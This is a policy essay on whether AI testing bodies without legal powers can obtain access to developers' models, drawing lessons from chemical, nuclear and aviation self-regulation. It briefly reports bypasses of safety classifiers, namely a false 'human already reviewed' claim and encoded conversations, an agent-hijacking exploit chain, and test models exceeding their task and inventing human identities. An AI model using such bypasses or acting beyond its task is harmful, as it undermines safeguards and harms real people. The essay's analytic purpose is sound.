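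King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Certification brought in better-informed outsiders, but certifiers cannot fine anyone, so the later results are consistent with that suggestion. The results would also make sense if certifiers mostly checked management procedures, or if members had already made the cheap improvements. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation. He added that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

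### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979 persuaded American utilities that an accident at one company's reactor could ruin them all. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and judged this self-regulation a surprising success.

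INPO relies on peer inspection. Every couple of years it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, examines training and maintenance, and questions managers. The loaned staff do the same jobs at their own plants, so they know where a plant is likely to cut corners. INPO grades the plant and reports privately to the utility's chief executive. It also shows chief executives at closed meetings how their plants compare, and few want to come last in front of their peers.

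INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can do both, and INPO can report its inspectors' findings to the NRC. In their summary of Rees's argument, King and Lenox repeat his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

#### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of this arrangement. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaigning group. A year later INPO reported that the decline had continued. Its president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the utility's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

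The NRC had no more success at first. In June 1986 it fined the utility $200,000 for a series of operator errors and, according to NRC records, complained to the chairman about the operators' complacency. Operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the utility to shut down the reactors after checking information from an investigation that had only just begun (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

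INPO made its harshest criticism more than nine months after the shutdown. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in management, as Three Mile Island Alert reports. The utility's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and wrote in his covering note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. In September the utility decided not to contest a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

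At Peach Bottom, INPO criticised the plant privately for more than two years without getting it fixed, and condemned it publicly only after the NRC had closed it. King and Lenox's account could suggest instead that peer inspectors raised the alarm and the regulator then acted, because they write that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO's public letter probably still helped to force out the utility's president, which the shutdown alone had not done. But by then the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them, so it could hardly ignore INPO's opinion.

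Evidence from one plant cannot establish how well INPO worked elsewhere. The main reason to doubt Rees's wider conclusion is that every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from peer pressure. King and Lenox point to two further advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by helping another improve.

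### Firms that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. They examined whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, improved their compliance after making such a promise between 1993 and 2003. Facilities made this commitment through the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations.

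Regulators could always inspect these facilities and penalise violations, but they watched some more closely than others and had threatened only some. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors. The finding about competitors fits Bowles's view of why honest firms want regulators to punish cheats.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise if they had made it without an explicit threat. They think enforcement can either support or weaken a firm's own sense that it ought to comply, which is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of the benign big gun.

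Facilities with a poor record of compliance, where regulators most needed self-regulation to work, were significantly less likely to keep their promise to self-regulate. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The main reason to doubt the findings is that regulators do not choose at random which firms to threaten and inspect. A firm that promises to reform only after a threat may never have intended to, in which case the threat did not cause its failure to reform. Regulators may also inspect large plants with better managers more heavily. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as past violations, but they have no data on a manager's sincerity. The study also did not include any firms that nobody could punish, so it compares more enforcement with less.

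### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed into the mountains of northern Virginia and killed 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend pilots' licences, wanted people to report dangerous mistakes before they led to crashes. In April 1975 it started a reporting programme and promised not to discipline people who used it.

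Few people sent safety reports to the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that many in aviation did not trust the agency because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA had no power over pilots and no interest in punishing them.

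Pilots, air traffic controllers and others sent their reports straight to NASA. Its analysts could phone the reporter for details and then removed identifying information, aiming to finish within 72 hours. NASA passed on a reporter's name only if the report described a crime or an accident. If anyone filed a report in time, the FAA waived discipline against everybody involved in the incident, except in serious cases such as reckless flying.

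The number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA received more than 5,000 a year, while the system's designers had expected 2,000. About 70 per cent contained information about human error. One pilot was approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night when a controller cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second report of this kind, and NASA alerted the FAA, which then changed its procedures.

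#### The waiver and the go-between

The waiver already existed in 1975, when hardly anyone was reporting, so it cannot explain the tenfold rise by itself. NASA's arrival and the support of the pilots' and controllers' associations, which agreed to recommend the new system to their members, probably caused most of the rise. But the waiver seems to have mattered too. The FAA ran a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971 but withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

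In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He said the waiver had prevented 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The pilots' and controllers' associations objected, and so did the congressman who oversaw the FAA. His subcommittee pressed Bond for evidence, and the FAA compromised.

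The waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA had not already found that person in violation since the programme began. The FAA could also record the violation while dropping the penalty. The law firm Shackelford describes much the same arrangement in *FAA updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, and adds that the violation must be inadvertent. According to CFI Notebook's guide for flight instructors, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA treats a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude". The FAA is therefore more lenient with people who cooperate, as responsive regulation recommends, although they send their reports to NASA.

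The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the aviation training company Boldmethod. But nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and the number of reports does not show how many accidents were prevented.

People's motives for reporting are also uncertain. The pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver. Yet Eisenbraun cites an analysis which found that only about 3 per cent of reports concerned matters on which the FAA might have taken enforcement action, so most people may have reported for the sake of safety. But a pilot who isn't sure whether he broke a rule may also file just in case, and his report would fall outside the 3 per cent if the FAA never pursued the incident.

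### Testing the three hypotheses

Responsible Care offers the clearest support for the view that sanctions are necessary. Its members made a promise that nobody could enforce, and their pollution fell no faster than non-members'. Peach Bottom adds some support, because the plant stayed dangerous through years of criticism and a modest fine and closed only when the NRC ordered it to. Short and Toffel's results support regular inspection more than they support threats. Researchers did not observe the same programme with and without sanctions in any of these cases, so the evidence that sanctions are necessary is suggestive at best.

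INPO and NASA show that an organisation without sanctions can obtain valuable information while another body holds the power to punish. The NRC could step in when INPO's criticism failed, whereas the FAA agreed to punish less if people reported to NASA. In both cases the regulator's response depended on the conduct in question. A utility could avoid a shutdown by running its reactors properly, and a pilot could avoid a suspension by filing a form. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic had no such link to testing.

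The idea that private benefit is enough to secure cooperation is best supported where cooperating takes little effort or money. A pilot can fill in a form in a few minutes, and many apparently do so even with no penalty to escape. Joining Responsible Care also took fairly little, and large, well-known firms were especially likely to join. Cutting emissions took much more, and the benefit of a better reputation was too small or too widely shared to motivate firms to do it. Chemical firms could free-ride on each other's efforts, as AI developers hoping to avert a law can.

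None of the cases fully tests this idea, because every industry had a regulator with legal powers. Even the pilots who had no penalty to avoid by reporting needed a licence from the FAA. Britain's arrangement with AI developers has no such regulator, so it is a more extreme test than any of the four cases.

### How far the cases apply to AI developers

Responsible Care may understate how willing developers will be to give AISI access to their models. The programme offered members a share in the industry's reputation, whereas a developer that lets AISI test a model gets a private benefit, such as a list of flaws that its competitors never see. There are also only a handful of leading developers, so a refusal is easier to notice than one inactive member among 160. But the programme's record gives more reason to worry about what happens after a test. Outside certifiers examined the chemical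 firms, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. A developer could likewise let AISI test its model, publicise the test and leave the flaws unfixed.

INPO's methods would be hard to copy in AI. Utilities could lend one another engineers without losing customers because they sold electricity in separate territories. An AI developer is unlikely to let a competitor's engineers watch its staff in the weeks before a launch. Government testers avoid this problem because they do not sell models, but the developer must still trust them to keep its secrets. The pressure that shared danger put on utilities might carry over to AI better than INPO's methods, since each developer has a reason to want the others tested, though not necessarily to be tested first.

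NASA's system depends on anonymity, which AISI cannot offer in the same way. Analysts can delete a pilot's name and still learn from the report, but AISI's staff need the model itself, and they know whose it is. The system is better suited to reports of accidents and near misses, such as the two hacking incidents of summer 2026. An engineer could describe what went wrong to a trusted body that removed the company's name before sharing the lesson. A waiver would be harder to arrange in Britain, because there is no penalty to waive. The EU's AI Office can impose fines and could in principle reduce them for developers that promptly report their own failures.

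In Short and Toffel's study, frequent inspection helped firms keep their promises. Factories cannot turn away EPA inspectors, but testing bodies such as AISI would need the developer's consent to inspect. This suggests that a right to inspect might help testing bodies more than a power to fine, at least with developers that already mean well.

Secrecy also makes failure harder to detect. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law made factories report their emissions whether or not they had joined, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers can mostly choose which test results to publish, so if their voluntary promises were failing as the chemical industry's did, outsiders might take years to find out.

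## The argument that a friendly body gets better access

AI developers largely decide what outsiders see, so a testing body without legal powers has to make them want to show it more. The friendly view holds that a body can do this by being helpful and easy to work with. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A testing body cannot compel a developer to give it access.
2. A developer gives access when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
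3. A body that helps developers and supports innovation raises the benefits and lowers the costs.

Supporters conclude that friendliness secures access.

This means making cooperation worthwhile without any threat. As in the repeated game with an agency that cannot punish, the benefits of access (B) must be at least as large as its burdens (A).

The first premise is true of AISI and CAISI, although the White House can pressure developers in ways that CAISI cannot. The second is close to a truism, because "benefits" could cover anything a company might want. It becomes useful only once we know what developers gain and lose.

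Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion goes too far, because a friendly body can raise B and lower A and still leave A larger. Suppose a test is worth £4m to a developer, takes £1m of staff time and delays the launch by five days. Each day of delay costs £0.2m for an ordinary model and £3m for an urgent one. The developer would agree to a test of the ordinary model, which costs £2m in total, but refuse a test of the urgent one, which costs £16m. If an obliging tester cut the delay to one day, testing the urgent model would cost £4m and the developer would be just willing. The tester could do this without losing anything by starting earlier, but if it dropped four days of work instead, it would gain access by making the test less thorough.

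### What developers gain

The most detailed evidence about benefits comes from two accounts that developers published on 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and CAISI's experts later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

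For OpenAI, AISI worked on a different problem, trying from May 2025 to get around the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models for biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI repeatedly strengthened a prototype and AISI attacked it again, and the two teams met roughly once a week. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack that worked on all kinds of harmful requests would probably have set off enough alarms for OpenAI to ban them before they finished.

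Anthropic had both bodies attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get harmful answers out of its models. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the system did not detect them. Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and redesigned the system.

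Governments also know things that companies cannot easily learn. Hiring more hackers does not give a developer access to nuclear secrets, for example. Anthropic mentions governments' expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how an enemy might attack. In an account of its work on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US Energy Department's laboratories, Anthropic says the government supplied knowledge of the subject and the company supplied technical skill.

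Cooperation also brings public credibility. OpenAI says that outside analysis builds trust in its systems and that the collaboration increases adoption of AI, which is also good for sales. OpenAI has a political interest in CAISI too. In a statement on state and federal law, it calls for a stronger CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime. A developer that prefers one federal tester to many state regulators has a reason to help that tester succeed, however friendly its staff are. To that extent, its cooperation does depend on the threat of state regulation.

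Both companies chose what to include in these accounts, and neither describes a delayed launch or a serious disagreement with the testers. Nearly all the detail concerns flaws in safeguards, which a developer can fix while keeping its product on sale. OpenAI says that CAISI had evaluated its models' hacking, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but it gives no results. Developers would welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release much less than a list of bugs. The accounts therefore show that developers value the kind of testing they might have paid for anyway, but they are weaker evidence that developers would value testing that could stop a launch.

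### What developers risk

Giving testers access can cause delay, and it also takes staff time. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI, and Anthropic kept daily contact with the testers during critical phases. Both companies say working this closely improved the testing, so a body that wants good results has to ask companies for a lot of work.

Deep access also makes a leak more harmful. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, which together would be very useful to an attacker. Organisations that hold such material are likely to attract thieves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key and used it to run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection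 its staff had accidentally left open. METR believes neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

A test can also go wrong and embarrass the developer. In summer 2026, agents in an AISI test invented human identities. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts this incident among three major cases of AI agents escaping their confines. AISI ran the test, but the models belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

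Finally, the testers may find something the developer would rather not know, or would rather keep from others. A friendly body can ease this concern by reporting privately and giving the company time to respond, and it can reduce the risk of leaks by testing on the developer's computers. But these methods depend on discretion and good security, and a stern regulator could use them too.

### Whether the new names improved access

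Both bodies dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, AISI in February and CAISI in June, and the Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. An August 2025 update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes a shift in emphasis towards American leadership in AI standards, national security and innovation. NIST used similar language in a notice about the work with OpenAI and Anthropic, writing that CAISI had brought together experts to "protect American AI innovations" and had been assisting American developers for the past year.

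Access grew after both bodies changed their names. AISI began its biological work with OpenAI three months after its change. CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, a month after its own change, and OpenAI called this work an expansion of their partnership. According to BABL AI, CAISI also reaffirmed its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in new memoranda. Three more developers signed agreements in May 2026.

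But much of this began under the old names. When the US AI Safety Institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, so it was offering help before it began describing its work in terms of innovation. Anthropic describes a relationship that started with consultations and deepened over about a year, as one would expect when two organisations learn to trust each other.

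Other things changed at the same time. Models became more capable, so developers had more to fear from misuse. Companies began selling agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot if someone hijacks them. A new American administration took office, and developers had reason to please it. Any of these changes could have increased access even if neither body had changed its name.

METR did not rebrand itself as a friend of innovation, yet its access also deepened over the same period. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This suggests that something common to all the evaluators, such as the growing power of the models, explains part of the increase, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic had its own reasons for choosing METR. Access can also fall without any change in tone, as AISI's did when it lapsed in autumn 2026.

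The new name may have helped CAISI indirectly, because an administration that disliked regulation might have closed a body with "safety" in its name. That would be a good reason to change the name, but it concerns politicians' goodwill more than developers'.

The word "friendly" also covers several different things. The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. In their accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic praised the testers' skill at breaking into systems. A pleasant tester who found nothing would be of little use to them except as publicity. The evidence for premise 3 is therefore fairly good if the premise means that useful, discreet testers get more access, but poor if it means that using pro-innovation language gets testers more access.

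### If developers no longer need the help

Developers are expanding their own testing. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns on its biological safeguards. Anthropic lists internal research teams that look for emerging risks, alongside outside evaluators and subject experts. As these teams improve, government testers will have fewer flaws left to find. In the earlier example, a test was worth £4m to the developer. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaws that account for three quarters of that value, the test is worth only £1m, and the developer refuses access even to the ordinary model.

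One reply is that internal teams keep missing vulnerabilities. OpenAI had already tested ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found a way in. The attack needed experts in ordinary computer security and in AI to work together, and OpenAI says combining the two fields will require new methods. Government testers also still have secret knowledge that a company's staff cannot gain just by becoming better at testing.

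Private evaluators can give a developer independent credibility, which its own staff cannot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators it works with, and reports early discussions with several others. AISI and CAISI may therefore have to compete for access. Competition could make testers faster and more skilled, but a developer that can choose its examiner may prefer a lenient one. Government bodies will be in the strongest position where they know something that no private evaluator does.

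### If developers share only the models that look safe

Before testing starts, a developer usually knows more about its models than the testers do. It could therefore offer them the models it expects to do well and find reasons to withhold the others. Suppose a damaging result would cost it £20m. If the developer puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected loss is £1m. At 50 per cent, it is £10m, which might easily outweigh everything the testers can offer. The body would then see the models that least needed testing, and its good results would make the industry look safer than it was.

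The accounts from 2025 partly answer this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers unfinished safeguards and must have expected the testers to break them, since the exercise was meant to find weaknesses. Bad news is useful to a developer when it arrives privately and early enough to act on. The objection is stronger when a problem is expensive to fix or the developer expects the result to become public.

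Another reply is that refusing access can itself make people suspicious. If everyone knows that developers give testers their safe models, people will suspect any model that is withheld. The developer of a fairly safe model will then want it tested, and eventually only the most dangerous models will go untested. This works well if customers and politicians can see which models the testers received and what they could examine. At present they often cannot, so a developer can refuse without arousing much suspicion.

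### Softened findings and capture

A body that depends on a company's goodwill may start to protect it. An official who has to ask the company for its next model in three months has a reason to choose mild words about this one. She might leave out a doubtful finding or accept a promise to fix a problem later, even if nobody bribed her or asked her to.

Testers and developers also have ties beyond testing. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined the coalition behind AISI's Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now examines models from companies that are also its partners, and that it would not want to offend.

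In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite studied a similar worry, using data on Australian nursing home inspectors to see whether ties to industry made them soft. Makkai and Braithwaite found three forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems homes had meeting the standards, and some lacked toughness. An inspector could show one of these attitudes without the others.

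The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between regulators and the industry they oversee. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. The other two forms of capture were associated with hoping to get an industry job later, but not with having held one. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules in practice. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave, so an agency could become softer over time even if no individual inspector's attitudes changed.

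Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends mostly on an official's situation, and they reject restrictions on hiring from industry as a flawed remedy. Later research partly supports them. Zheng's *The revolving door* (2015) describes a growing number of studies that either find no clear evidence of capture or find that the revolving door makes regulators more aggressive. This is good news for AISI, which needs people with industry experience and could hardly replace them.

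The situation of AI testers is more worrying. The nursing home inspectors were enforcing legal standards, and a manager could not keep out an inspector he disliked, whereas a developer can refuse access to AISI. If capture comes from the situation officials work in, then having to ask for access repeatedly should produce it, even among officials who feel no sympathy for the industry.

Capture need not ruin a testing body, though. A publication by the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, argues that regulatory capture is not always as devastating as people claim, and it cites past successes in making food, water and roads safer. A tester that softened its public reports could still get flaws fixed in private. But the public would know less about the remaining dangers, and ministers who relied on those reports might see no need for a law.

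One remedy consistent with Makkai and Braithwaite's view would be to agree on the terms of publication before the test begins. Officials would then not have to decide how frank to be while hoping for access to the developer's next model. Developers might refuse such terms, but Anthropic has accepted some of them with METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but it has obtained substantial access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents used inside a company would act against that company's wishes.

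METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of one of Anthropic's public reports on the risks from its own models that was about AI doing research by itself. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from other sources. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

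On 20 October METR published a harsher review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims their makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low in July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

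Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. METR saw them in the internal version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could veto it or black out any part. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they made small changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

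Anthropic widened METR's access in October despite the criticism in May. Six METR staff received rights close to those of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). This is evidence against the claim that an evaluator without legal powers must be gentle.

Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. This may explain why it tolerates criticism, since nobody would believe praise from an evaluator that never criticised the company. A developer that wants public credibility has a reason to choose an evaluator that might embarrass it, and an evaluator that softens its findings makes itself less valuable.

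That reasoning holds only if readers can tell whether the evaluator has been frank. METR's next publications show how hard this can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that the missing evidence mattered, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

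Terms can also differ from one test to the next. When METR assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic had more influence over the wording than it would have in an ordinary review.

Critics think the arrangement is too weak to matter. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is understaffed and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the new access, but Anthropic can still end that access. Doing so would now be embarrassing, because Anthropic has announced the arrangement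 and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. That might be enough to stop Anthropic from shutting METR out over a critical report.

It is harder to know what would happen if METR's criticism threatened a launch, because in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the company's evidence but agreed that the risk was low, and the reports concerned models that Anthropic already had in use. Frankness might also harm AISI's access more than METR's, since a damning report from a government body is more likely to lead to a law. Anthropic has been unusually willing to invite criticism, and a developer that cared less about its reputation for safety would have less reason to put up with it from either body.

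## What access developers have given, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic let METR criticise it, and no government blocked this. AISI and CAISI have dealt with more developers over a longer period, so their record is a broader test of whether a body without legal powers can get access. In autumn 2026, their record also became a test of what happens when a stronger government objects.

### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

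In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies backed a plan for governments to help test the most advanced models before and after release. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The plan had no legal force, and each company could decide which models to submit and when.

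Five months later, AISI had received little of the promised access. In April 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let AISI test its forthcoming models before release. Anthropic had launched a new family of models in March without such a test, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was very difficult to put into practice. Google DeepMind had come closest by letting AISI test some Gemini models before their full release.

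Company insiders also told Politico that they feared setting a precedent. A developer might value British testers and still refuse them access if granting it to one government meant granting it to many. The worry was reasonable, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI.

AISI meanwhile tested models it could reach without special permission. In May 2024 it published results for five public models, without naming them. Access then improved. The American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and by November AISI had tested 16 models. Before the end of the year the two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

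Developers gave AISI better access between April and November 2024, although it gained no legal powers in that time. They may have come to trust the testers, or they may have been trying to prevent the binding law that Labour had promised before winning the July election.

### What the totals count

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*, which summarised the institute's first report on trends in AI. It tested 16 models in its first year and at least 15 more in the next 13 months. The pace was steady, though AISI may have examined the later models more thoroughly.

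In the United States, the number of developers with agreements grew from two in August 2024 to five in May 2026. The arrangement survived a change of president, though NIST says the earlier partnerships were renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

CAISI's total of more than 40 is not comparable with AISI's count of models because it is a count of evaluations, and a single model can go through several. NIST does not make clear how many of these evaluations took place before release, although some involved models that were still unreleased in May 2026.

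Testing before release depends entirely on the developer's consent, but much of the testing after release does not. A total that combines both kinds of testing could therefore rise even while developers became less willing to share unreleased models.

The totals also omit how many frontier models developers released, so they don't give the share that AISI tested. Testing 30 models would mean missing five if Western developers released 35, but half if they released 60. The closest thing to a rate is Narayan's statement in August 2026 that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He was the minister responsible and had an interest in the policy looking successful, but his claim was specific enough that a developer could have contradicted it.

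Cavanaugh and Camilleri give some indication of how useful the access was, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department for the claim that pre-release tests had identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

### Developers outside the agreements

Meta and Amazon backed the testing plan at Bletchley, but neither was among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026. Meta did accept some outside testing that year, when it took part in METR's pilot assessment. Narayan's "almost" also means there may be exceptions among Western companies in Britain.

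The larger gap is among Chinese developers. China's government signed the Bletchley summit's general declaration on AI risks, but none of the country's developers joined the testing plan, and none has a public agreement with CAISI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, but they did not require it to give anyone access to a model.

CAISI has instead tested models from Z.ai and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, after their release, by running the published weights. CAISI can examine the models very thoroughly this way, but it gets no head start on attackers, who can download the same weights on the same day. If it finds a dangerous ability, nobody can recall the copies. A Chinese developer also has little reason to offer CAISI an unreleased model, because the centre's tasks include tracking America's foreign competitors.

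Friendliness and the threat of a British law have little influence on these companies. A Chinese developer may not care about its reputation in London, and one that gives away its model weights loses few sales when a government stops buying from it.

### How deep the access went

The best-documented case of deep access is AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models. AISI also deliberately left the internet connected, which was its usual practice in such tests at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

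Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 by June, so AISI ran these tests after release, in late July. No member of the public could have done this kind of testing. The findings embarrassed Anthropic, but it still published its own analysis alongside a further AISI report on 23 October.

OpenAI gave AISI access for a different purpose, to evaluate a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and its monitorability (how well people can tell what it is doing and why). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests of the model, has a separate section on each. The card is dated 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, so AISI must have done at least some of this work before the launch. Tests of monitorability usually depend on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers tend to hide from customers, so AISI probably saw more than a customer would.

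Much less is public about how long AISI gets to test models, but METR's access offers a rough comparison. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through a software connection for 10 business days before Anthropic released it in September 2026. That is about as long as AISI estimated for a light, automated round of testing, and well short of the several weeks it wanted for a model with much greater abilities. Even a developer that welcomes outside testers may therefore give them only enough time for the quickest kind of test.

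### The interruption of autumn 2026

#### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched a new model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 would refuse fewer requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offered it only to people and organisations it had vetted.

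A week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which relayed the story, this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute. American testers had received the model. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access quickly.

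The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which neither confirmed nor denied the report. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) noted that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. It is therefore well established that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but the reason is less certain.

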